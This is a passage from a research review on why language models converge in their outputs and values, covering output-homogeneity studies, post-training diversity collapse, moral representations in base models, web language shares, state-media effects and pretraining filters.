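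For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too weak, because any two people who answer the same question in English will use some of the same words. A fairer baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated a median of 0.70 or 0.72 for such pairs, depending on how they sorted the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, which they take to be the threshold for convergence in *Artificial Hivemind*. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the 0.1 to 0.2 figure as a guide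 to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

Some repetition remains after this correction. In the original study, pairs of answers from the same model passed 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The evidence for agreement between models is weaker, because their average similarities start at 0.71, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. This comparison is approximate, since the studies used different selections of models and one reports averages while the other reports medians. The new baseline may also be too strict, because it consists of answers written by models. If all models share a style, that style raises the baseline and hides some of the convergence.

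Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and found the 50 most similar answers in the pool. These came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that they would all come from one model if every model's answers were distinctive, and from about 22 if the models' answers were indistinguishable. The measured figure is between the two, and nobody knows what it would be for 25 human writers.

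Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the models' agreement comes from accurately predicting human text. When Schaeffer and colleagues checked 43 of the original models, 90% of the answers to a request for a metaphor involving time mentioned a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus. If 90% of human writers would choose it too, the models are reproducing their training text accurately, but if only 40% would, the models exaggerate a human habit, and accurate prediction can't be the whole explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that chatbots had written most of them. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so this example shows more agreement than most.

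### The stage at which answers narrow

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that this sameness starts in pretraining and that post-training reveals or magnifies it. They first measured how similar each model's answers were to one another after every stage of post-training, using the same 100 requests and embedding program as Jiang and colleagues.

| Model | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
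|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that models already converge strongly after SFT, before any preference training. This holds for Olmo 3, but the stricter baseline makes it doubtful for Tülu 3. After SFT, the Tülu models score 0.71 and 0.73, hardly more than we would expect from answers with different ideas. Most of their excess similarity appears during preference training. However, nearly the same requests produced the most uniform answers after SFT and after the later stages, as we would expect if those stages strengthened existing tendencies.

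The table leaves out the base models, since they need special prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include one. They followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model along three routes and measured how far apart the meanings of 16 answers to each prompt were, averaging over 15 tasks:

| Route | Change at SFT | Change at preference training | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
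|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which learns from two teacher models' reasoning | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which learns from more varied sources | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model | – | – | – | 93% |

The base model's answers were much more varied than either assistant's, and the choice of post-training data affected when that variety disappeared. Training on narrow data from two teachers removed most of it at once. The Instruct model starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, but training on broader data restored some of the variety.

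These results and those of Fortier and colleagues could both be right, although they appear to conflict. If the helpful assistant is one of the more repetitive characters that a base model can imitate, post-training would reduce variety simply by selecting it, as the persona selection model describes. In that case, a base model should become repetitive when a prompt makes it write as an assistant.

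### Rivers, thieves and sandwiches

Fortier and colleagues tested this with metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, which taught it the format "[topic] is a ...". None of the 30 metaphors concerned the five topics or used the comparisons under study. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic. For most topics, one comparison was clearly more common than the others. The model tended to call time a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. On average, the most common comparison made up 39% of the answers.

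Next they added a single example for each topic. When the example used the most common comparison, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, with an average of 69%. When it used the sixth most common, the share reached only 1% to 12%. Examples with implausible food comparisons, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", had no visible effect. The model still compared time to a river, even though its training data had paired the same request with a sandwich. It adopted the sandwich comparison only when the training set contained five to seven copies of the example. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, although they acknowledge that repeating an example can overcome this limit.

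Some rough arithmetic suggests that the difference between amplifying and introducing is one of degree. A rise from 39% to 69% multiplies the odds by about 3.5. Suppose that each copy of an example has that effect on whatever comparison it contains, so that after $n$ copies

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 3.5^{\,n}.$$

If the sandwich starts with a probability of one in 10,000, one copy raises that to about one in 3,000, and the sandwich probably won't appear in 100 samples. Five copies raise the probability to 5%, and seven to 39%. The starting probability is invented, and real training doesn't follow such a neat rule. But the calculation shows that a model could learn equally from plausible and implausible examples and still appear to ignore the implausible ones.

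This makes the result less reassuring for anyone who hopes values from pretraining will persist. Commercial post-training sets are far larger than this one, and a developer who wants an assistant to refuse certain requests or treat groups equally can supply thousands of examples. Developers have no comparable reason to change which metaphors a model uses, such as describing time as a river, so metaphors are among the traits most likely to carry over from pretraining.

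For their last test, Fortier and colleagues did no fine-tuning at all. They gave three base models the words "Sure! Happy to help. Here is a metaphor about time: time is ..." and did the same for the other topics. With a plainer prompt, the metaphors had been varied. The assistant-like opening produced clear favourites:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
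| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |

Models can evidently be repetitive before any post-training, but agreement between them is less consistent. Llama, Olmo and Qwen all favour the same comparison for doubt and for language, and related ones for hope. For time, however, Olmo and Qwen would both choose a thief in at least 65% of paired samples ($0.85 \times 0.76$), while Llama and Olmo could give the same answer in at most 24%.

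The time example is weak evidence that some agreement arises after pretraining. Fortier and colleagues print one answer from each Olmo 3 checkpoint after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, at both sizes, and all of them call time a river. If those answers are typical, post-training changed Olmo's favourite from the base model's thief to a river, bringing it into agreement with Llama. A handful of answers can't establish this, especially as the request was worded differently. But favourites can change after pretraining. In Llama, the favourite after the researchers' SFT matched the base model's for only two topics, time and doubt.

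Prompts can also change which metaphor a model produces. When the prompt included three familiar metaphors as examples, the response was a river metaphor 82% of the time, compared with 27% when the three examples were less conventional. Fortier and colleagues suspect that base models hold several strong associations and that the prompt or the post-training data determines which one appears.

The favourites also may not come from human writing in any simple way. In a preliminary analysis, the frequency of a comparison in the pretraining corpus was not enough to predict convergence. Another possible source is chatbots' replies posted online, which all three models are recent enough to have been trained on. "Sure! Happy to help" sounds much more like a chatbot than a poet, so the prompt may have made the models imitate older assistants. Testing an older model such as Pythia would help to separate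 the two explanations.

### Moral distinctions in base models

Similar answers can express opposite values, as "Abortion should be legal" and "Abortion should be illegal" do with a difference of two letters. Karouzos and colleagues found something similar with a set of questions about contested values. The Think model's answers had become 78% less diverse in meaning by their main measure, but a program that detects contradictions showed that the answers still often conflicted. The researchers couldn't tell whether these conflicts reflected a range of views or incoherence.

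Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models instead. They used moral foundations theory, which divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they had about 200 short scenarios. They recorded a model's internal activity $h$ at the end of each scenario and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios from the average for the target foundation:

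$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{target}} - \bar{h}_{\text{contrast}}.$$

This gives a direction $v$ in the model's activity. To check it, they ran seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured how far the model's activity on each post pointed along $v$, scaled to length 1. In all 35 combinations of model and foundation, posts about the foundation scored significantly higher than comparison posts. The average gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

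Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone produces separate representations of all five foundations. The gaps are real but fairly modest. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of $d$ means that a post about the foundation outscores a comparison post with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. This probability is 55% for the smallest gap and 69% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also reported the layer with the largest gap in each network, which makes the results look slightly stronger.

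Post-training affected these representations differently across models. It widened the gap for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. The larger Llama hardly changed. The model families thus appear to have learned the same broad distinctions in pretraining, which post-training then modified in different ways. If post-training were the main source of these shared distinctions, we would expect the base models to lack them, or post-training to change them more uniformly.

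The directions also affect what models say. When Yu and colleagues added $v$ to a model's activity, its answers on a moral questionnaire gave more weight to the foundation, and subtracting $v$ had the opposite effect. This worked in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, counting both base and tuned versions. The result is good evidence that the models use these representations, but because the same direction can be used to raise or lower a foundation's weight, it doesn't show how much weight a model gives the foundation by default.

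*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* tests whether base models can make moral judgments that agree with people's. The method begins with a set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and gives a few of them random labels of true or false. It then keeps proposing new labels, in search of a set with a high value of

$$\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}\big) - \text{penalty for contradictions}.$$

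Here $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$, and the base model supplies the probabilities. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from the others. The researchers use people's judgments only at the end, for comparison with the labels.

On a collection of everyday norms, the labels matched people's judgments at least 81% of the time for all four base models. On a second benchmark, ETHICS, accuracy depended on the kind of moral question. On commonsense morality, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% with ordinary prompting to 86%, and Mistral 7B improved from 67% to 96%. Both models reached only 60% on utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant.

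These accuracies limit how much two base models can disagree. If two models label the same claims with accuracies $a$ and $b$, and each claim has only two possible labels, they must agree on at least a fraction $a + b - 1$ of the claims. Llama and Mistral therefore gave the same label to at least 82% of the commonsense claims. On the utilitarian questions, the guaranteed agreement is only 20%.

High agreement between models on the commonsense questions in ETHICS may not mean much, because the benchmark excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which most annotators agreed. The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Some of the longer cases also come from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour, so the models may have been trained on the original posts and the verdicts. That would be a direct case of shared text producing shared answers,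 but it would not be evidence of a general moral outlook.

### Knowing a distinction and taking a side

A base model can represent the difference between loyalty and betrayal, or label betrayal "wrong" as most annotators would, without favouring loyalty in its default answers. The experiments on moral foundations and unsupervised labels mainly provide evidence that base models can make such distinctions.

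In the labelling study, the researchers asked models whether various groups have certain human rights and counted denials as signs of bias. Base models failed in about 12% of cases and chat models in about 10%. Failures became much less common when the researchers changed the wording from "have the right" to "should have the right". Some of the original denials may therefore have reflected the fact that many people lack these rights, rather than a judgment that they shouldn't have them.

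The unsupervised method shows slightly more than that the knowledge is present, because it works only when a concept is salient to the base model, meaning that the model readily uses it to sort examples. Text contains many other consistent ways to sort the same claims, such as by what a cynic would say or what is legal, yet the search arrived at something close to ordinary moral judgment. With ordinary prompting, however, Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better than chance on the everyday norms, so the model did not reliably express this judgment by default, even though it was easy to bring out.

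Evidence of a preference has to come from choices between things that people value, and the base models agree less on those choices. In the word rankings that Christian and colleagues collected, for example, the Llama and Gemma base models lean in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines whether models side with a person's own wishes or with the norms of their culture. Instruction tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards personal wishes, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. Post-training therefore doesn't simply uncover preferences that all base models share, nor does it always replace their differences with a common standard.

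None of these studies measures how much of the models' agreement on contested values existed before post-training. Researchers could measure this with the paired choices that Mazeika and colleagues used, because a base model assigns probabilities to "A" and "B" even if it can't hold a conversation. They would put the same choices to several base models and to the assistants built from them, then compare the agreement within each group. They would need to try several prompts, given how much the examples changed the metaphors.

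## Whose values does web text carry, and what does the mix of languages change?

If language models get common values from shared text, those values come from the people who wrote that text and put it online. Human populations contribute very unequally to the web, whereas they all carry the human genome.

### Languages in Common Crawl

Common Crawl runs a program on each HTML page that detects up to three languages, and counts the page under the first. In a 2024 post, Common Crawl (2024) admitted that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to suggest sites to visit. In the crawl of March 2026, English still accounted for 41% of pages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a test of models' grammar and translation in 30 languages, list the shares beside the number of people who speak each language as a first or second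 language. The last column divides one by the other:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Share per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 6.5% |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% | 5.1% |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% | 4.6% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 4.4% |
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | 2.7% |
| French | 310 | 4.61% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.83% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.45% |
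| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.18% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.06% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.01% |

English has by far the most pages, but fewer per speaker than Polish, Japanese or German, partly because so many people speak it only as a second language. Basque and Tamil have the same share of pages, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. Page counts probably exaggerate some of these gaps. The language detector tends to miss pages in non-Latin scripts. Burkert and colleagues also note that the Philippine web is mostly in English, so Filipinos' opinions can reach a model through English pages rather than Tagalog ones.

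Other counts of the web differ. W3Techs, which counts sites rather than pages, found that 49.5% were in English in August 2026. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates partly by modelling that only about 20% of all web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. If that estimate is right, Common Crawl over-represents English even relative to the web. But a model learns from the pages its developer downloads, so the crawl's figures matter more here.

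Developers then change the proportions again. The Olmo 3 developers kept only English web pages, and English made up over 93% of GPT-3's training data. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) finds that English accounts for 57% of the volume of datasets shared on Hugging Face, and multilingual datasets that include English account for another 30%. Corpora without English are also unbalanced. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, shows that Russian makes up 13.3% of the documents in FineWeb-2 and Standard Arabic 1.3%.

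### From speakers to authors

A page's language is weak evidence of its author's country. In Common Crawl's March 2025 crawl, 55% of web addresses were on generic domains such as .com, which don't indicate a location, and 42% were on national domains. An American, a Nigerian and an Indian could all write in English on a .com site. Common Crawl publishes no statistics on authors' age or education.

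There is better evidence on who can write online at all. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, point out that contributing to the internet takes money, literacy, education, secure housing and the inclination to do it. They cite figures from 2020–2021, when about 98% of people in Northern Europe were online, compared with 29% in Africa. Those figures are old, and they count everyone online, including the many people who read the web but never publish anything on it.

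The platform people write on also affects whether their values reach the training text. Common Crawl obeys the instructions that sites leave for crawlers and tries not to overload their servers, so the most prominent sites tend to be under-represented. Crawlers also can't reach private group chats, so someone who discusses politics only in those chats contributes nothing, while someone with a public blog may contribute hundreds of pages.

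Some pages have no human author in the usual sense. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that AI-written or AI-edited text is more common on English-only pages in Common Crawl than on bilingual ones. The gap grew from 2.2 percentage points in February 2023 to 12.7 in August 2026.

Even if everyone had equal access, text would still be a poor sample of what people value, because people with some opinions write much more than people with others. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the population holds a view, and each of these people writes $k$ times as many pages about it as each person who rejects it. The share of pages that support the view is then

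$$\frac{pk}{pk + (1-p)}.$$

If 10% of people hold a view and each writes 20 times as much as anyone else, they produce 69% of the pages. A model that predicted this text perfectly would endorse the view 69% of the time, which matches the share of pages but is about seven times the share of people who hold the view.

People rarely write about values that nearly everybody takes for granted. Few parents, for example, post that they fed their children today. People also write for an audience, and in advertisements, job applications and sermons they present the values they want readers to see. A text may therefore be kinder than its author, or angrier if anger attracts more readers.

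Some people publish much more than others, which might help explain why some assistants scored further towards self-expression than Sweden on the World Values Survey map. National averages include people who have never published anything. If people who write a lot are also more tolerant and secular than their compatriots, a model that predicts text accurately could score beyond every national average before post-training begins. Nobody has tested this, and post-training could produce the same result.

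### GPT-3's American accent

Johnson and colleagues were among the few academics with access to GPT-3 before its public release in November 2021. They used a base model with little later training. They prompted it to summarise texts that express clear cultural commitments, including laws, political speeches and philosophical works. Where they could, they compared the results with the World Values Survey and other international data.

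The summaries sometimes reversed the values of the original. They presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. They turned Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into an argument for controlling immigration, and a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed men and women have fixed natures. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents largely preserved the original values. Johnson and colleagues suggest that text negotiated by many countries is less prone to this kind of change.

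The mixture of authors plausibly explains the firearms case. If Americans wrote most of the English pages that discuss gun laws, a model is likely to continue a text on the subject as an American commentator would. The UN documents may have survived simply because the web contains many paraphrases of them in similar language.

However, the study was exploratory. The researchers chose texts that differ sharply from mainstream American values and interpreted the outputs themselves, so the examples show that the drift can happen, but not how often it does. The change to de Beauvoir's text doesn't look especially American, since writers in many countries give that sort of dating advice. Nobody can repeat the tests, because the original model no longer exists.

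Later work has mostly used assistants and surveys. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) asked five models survey questions in English, and their answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a review of this literature, describes resemblance to the United States or other Western countries as a recurring finding. In Arabic contexts, for example, models favoured Western names and norms. But the review also mentions that GPT-4's answers to a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. We wouldn't expect this result if models simply took on the values of the language most common in their training text.

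### Three effects of language

Language can affect a model's answers through the prompt, through each language's share of the corpus, and through which viewpoints people publish in that language. A simple model helps to separate these. Let $s_\ell$ be the fraction of relevant passages in language $\ell$ that endorse some view, and $w_\ell$ that language's share of the corpus. Across the whole corpus, the fraction is $g = \sum_k w_k s_k$. When the prompt is in language $\ell$, the model endorses the view with probability

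$$a_\ell = (1-\lambda)\, s_\ell + \lambda\, g,$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much the model carries over from one language to another. At $\lambda = 0$ it answers in each language as that language's writers do. At $\lambda = 1$ it gives the same answer in every language.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, and 70% of English passages and 30% of Chinese ones endorse the view:

| Corpus | Answer in English | Answer in Chinese |
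|---|---|---|
| 90% English, 10% Chinese | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Half English, half Chinese | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% English, but censorship cuts endorsement in Chinese text to 10% | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Changing the share of each language in the training text moves the model's answers in both languages in the same direction and leaves the gap between them at 0.20. Censoring text in one language mainly moves the answer in that language and widens the gap to 0.30. A difference between a model's answers in two languages is therefore poor evidence of how much text in each language the model was trained on, and better evidence that writers in those languages publish different views.

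In a real model, $\lambda$ would probably vary by language. For a language with very little text, the model has to rely more on text in other languages. This may be why models often give Western answers even when the question is in a non-Western language.

### The language of the prompt

Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, asked the same models about cultural values in more than one language. Each model was fairly consistent within one language, but it could express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and in English, which means $\lambda$ in the formula was less than 1.

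Models may answer differently across languages partly because they understand some languages poorly. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English text into 29 languages and back. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. When linguists wrote sentences to trick models into misjudging grammar, the best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that only partly understands a survey question in Khmer may give an unusual answer even if it has learned nothing about Cambodian values.

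Translation is less of a problem with the World Values Survey. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. The latest wave has more than 50 translations. Researchers can therefore ask a model the questions in the same words that interviewers use with people.

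People who share a language may still disagree. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 and three other recent models with survey respondents in 13 countries, using only seven languages. It has separate human answers from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for the Arabic questions, and from Britain, Kenya and the United States for the English ones. Where Britons and Kenyans give different answers, a model that gives one answer in English can't match both. So if a model's English answers match American opinion, the reason might be that English text has more American authors than British or Kenyan ones, which the share of English in the corpus doesn't measure.

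### More text, or different text?

The effect of a language's share of the corpus is hardest to isolate. Qwen's Chinese developers train it heavily on Mandarin, yet when The Economist questioned models in English, a Qwen model and one of Google's both came out further towards self-expression than Sweden. This hardly rules out an effect of the language mix, because the companies' models differ in many other ways. Zhong and colleagues found that different sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, differed more in their cultural values than models from different families did. The three Llamas presumably learned from the same mix of languages, so if size alone can change the answers that much, comparisons between companies can't reveal much about the mix.

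Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled test in a *Nature* study of how governments' control of the media affects language models. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* describes six linked studies, most of them about China.

The researchers first compared two sources of Chinese state-coordinated media with a large open corpus made from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents, about 1.64% of the Chinese-language text, shared substantial phrasing with the state material. That was over 40 times the rate for documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 23%. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other people had reposted the rest, so official phrases would often reach readers and models through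 ordinary web pages.

They then trained a small open model further on additional documents. After training on state-scripted news, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the unmodified model's nearly 80% of the time. Other Chinese media had less effect, and general Chinese text from the web had less still. If the language itself had caused the change, any Chinese text should have worked about as well, so the cause is more likely the viewpoint the text expresses than the amount of Chinese.

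*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own article in Good Authority, gives an example. Before the extra training, the model replied in Chinese that China was an autocratic country. Afterwards, it replied that China was not autocratic and its socialist system was a form of democracy. The effect was stronger for prompts in Chinese than in English, as we would expect from the formula. The researchers advise caution because recently seen documents influence models more, and in ordinary pretraining the state material would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

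Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on a commercial model, so the researchers looked for evidence in the models' behaviour. Commercial models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that those phrases appeared many times in their training data. Human raters also compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. For political questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For other questions the result was no different from chance, so the Chinese answers were not more positive in general.

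The last part of the study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, with a threshold of 70% of the language's speakers worldwide, according to Good Authority. This rule leaves out languages such as Spanish and Arabic, where no single government controls most of the text. Tech Policy Press' *Language models trained on state media sources launder propaganda* notes that the researchers measured each country's media freedom with the World Press Freedom Index. For countries with less media freedom, the models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than their answers in English. The models in the *Nature* paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.5 with 38 countries and found the same pattern.

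This result is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in ways that could also affect the text. Citizens may praise the government out of approval or fear of punishment. Companies may also do less post-training in Turkmen than in Swedish. The Chinese retraining experiment makes the researchers' explanation more credible, but it can't show how much of the pattern in other countries has the same cause.

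The study matters for the claim about common values because it is one of the few in which researchers changed the training text and the model's default answers changed with it. But approval of a government is a narrow part of anyone's values, and whether China is an autocracy is partly a question of fact. A model could learn official claims about politics without changing its answers about kindness or family duty. If several companies train on the same censored text, their models may also all become more favourable to the government in that language. Their answers would then agree because a government had removed other views from their shared source.

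State media also appear in English corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces them in the English FineWeb corpus. Some of these outlets are editorially independent, and others are under state control. Between a 2013 crawl and a 2025 crawl, state media fell from 0.4% of the corpus to 0.2%, while the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% to 93%. Multiplying these figures suggests that this share rose mainly because independent outlets fell from about 0.24% of the corpus to 0.01%. Controlled outlets went from about 0.15% to 0.19%, which is little change given the rounding. Some independent outlets may have started to block crawlers, in which case publishers' decisions to withhold text would also be changing the balance of viewpoints.

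### Similar answers in thirteen languages

If writers in different languages publish different views, we might expect models to vary more outside English. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) tested how similar models' answers are in 13 languages. The researchers took 30 open-ended requests in each language from a volunteer-written collection and sampled 50 answers to each from 23 open models. The collection also contains about three human answers to most requests, providing a human baseline that the original *Artificial Hivemind* study lacked.

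| Two answers to the same request | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

In 12 of the 13 languages, different models' answers were more alike than different people's. In Basque, people's answers were more alike, probably because the models handled the language poorly. The smallest models sometimes produced incoherent strings of characters in non-English languages, and these strings have little in common. When a single model answered the same Basque request repeatedly, its answers were still more alike than people's, though by a smaller margin than in any other language. Across languages, the gap between models and people was larger where models translated better.

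The result for different models is less secure than the same-model result. Davey and colleagues checked the same-model result with two other embedding programs and a measure of shared character sequences, but calculated similarity between different models with only one program. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the same-model result, but the researchers don't report this check for different models.

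Davey and colleagues conclude that English-centred pretraining isn't the only cause of sameness, but their results don't establish this. A model trained mostly on English could carry its habits into Japanese, and several such models would then resemble one another in Japanese too. The requests also differed from language to language, so the study compares models within each language and can't show whether a model gives the same answer in Japanese as in English. The 13 languages don't include Arabic, Hindi or any African language.

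High similarity can also hide opposite values, as with the two sentences about abortion. Suppose that two answers share a component of length $t$ for topic and style, and that their positions on the question point in opposite directions with length $s$. If these components are at right angles, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{t^2 - s^2}{t^2 + s^2}.$$

When position accounts for a tenth of the squared length, two answers that directly contradict each other have a similarity of 0.8, higher than the average between different models. The two replies about whether China is an autocracy use many of the same words. Conversely, two people could both advise a friend to put family first, but in such different words that their answers have a low similarity. The greater variety of the models' answers in Basque is therefore not evidence that they express a wider range of values in that language.

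## How does selecting and filtering the text change a model's values?

Governments can influence a model by changing what people publish, but developers ultimately choose which pages to train on, and that choice affects whose writing the model learns from.

### Blocklists, classifiers and repetition

A developer using a blocklist discards any page that contains a word on the list. A quality classifier scores pages, often by how closely they resemble examples of good text such as Wikipedia articles, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) calls blocklists negatively defined filters, because they specify what to remove, and quality classifiers positively defined filters, because they specify what to keep. Unusual writing, such as a page in a regional dialect, passes a blocklist if it contains no forbidden words, but a classifier may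 reject it because it doesn't resemble those examples.

Developers can also upweight a source, which means training on its pages more than once. The same calculation covers all three methods. If group $i$ wrote a share $s_i$ of the pages, and training uses each of its pages $k_i$ times on average, the group's share of the training text becomes

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i k_i}{\sum_j s_j k_j}.$$

Suppose that 1,000 pages discuss whether families should use care homes for elderly relatives. Journalists and academics wrote 800 of these pages, and 60% of their pages are in favour. Forum users wrote the other 200, of which 20% are in favour. The developer could treat the pages in several ways:

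| Developer's choice | Uses per professional page | Uses per forum page | Forum share of the text | Text in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1 | 1 | 20% | 52% |
| Blocklist | 0.95 | 0.70 | 16% | 54% |
| Quality classifier | 0.12 | 0.02 | 4% | 58% |
| Upweight the forum | 1 | 5 | 56% | 38% |

The classifier discards 90% of the pages, and it shifts the balance of opinion because it is six times as likely to keep a professional's page as a forum user's. If it had kept a tenth of each group's pages, 52% of the text would still be in favour, as before filtering.

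Even so, the classifier moves the overall figure by only six points. Forum users wrote a fifth of the pages, so removing all of those pages would raise the figure only to 60%. Upweighting has a larger effect because it can turn a minority into a majority. Filters matter more on topics that mainly one group discusses, where losing that group's pages may leave the model with little to learn from. Filters can also select within a group, for example by keeping the forum posts that sound most like journalism.

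### Whose writing do filters remove?

Early studies found that quality classifiers favour privileged writers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) used high-school newspaper articles to test the kind of classifier that filtered GPT-3's training data. The classifier favoured writers from cities and from areas with better-educated residents and more expensive homes. *AboutMe* (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves, and linked the social roles that filters favour to the topics they favour. For instance, a classifier that favours news will tend to favour the people who write it.

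More recent evidence concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he running" and "he be driving" are regular constructions. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a program to look for it in 12 open corpora. One of these, C4, is available with and without its blocklist. Judging by the document counts for the two versions, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the program had labelled as African American Language.

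The contrast is greater for FineWeb-Edu, which developers still use. The program found African American Language in 0.03% of FineWeb's documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep texts in the English associated with white Americans than texts in African American Language, particularly among social media posts and song lyrics.

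These counts are rough. When three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample from C4, they found features of it in fewer than half of the labelled texts, even where the program's confidence was highest. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so a spam filter would lower the count without removing anything written by a Black author. How people write is also an imperfect guide to their values. Many African Americans write online in standard English, and some texts resembling African American Language came from companies' social media accounts. FineWeb-Edu clearly contains very little African American Language, but nobody knows how much that changes the opinions in the corpus.

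Different filters also affect different groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples from the August 2024 Common Crawl and counted the people named in the text. One word list removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. The stricter of two quality classifiers removed far more text and affected men more, removing 33.1% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 44.6% of those that mentioned Western men. When people from former colonies are included, these figures imply that women's share of the mentions would fall from 21.5% to 21.2% with the word list but rise to 24.7% with the classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of the word list but not of the filters that remove the most text. Their study counts the people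 mentioned on a page, who often didn't write it.

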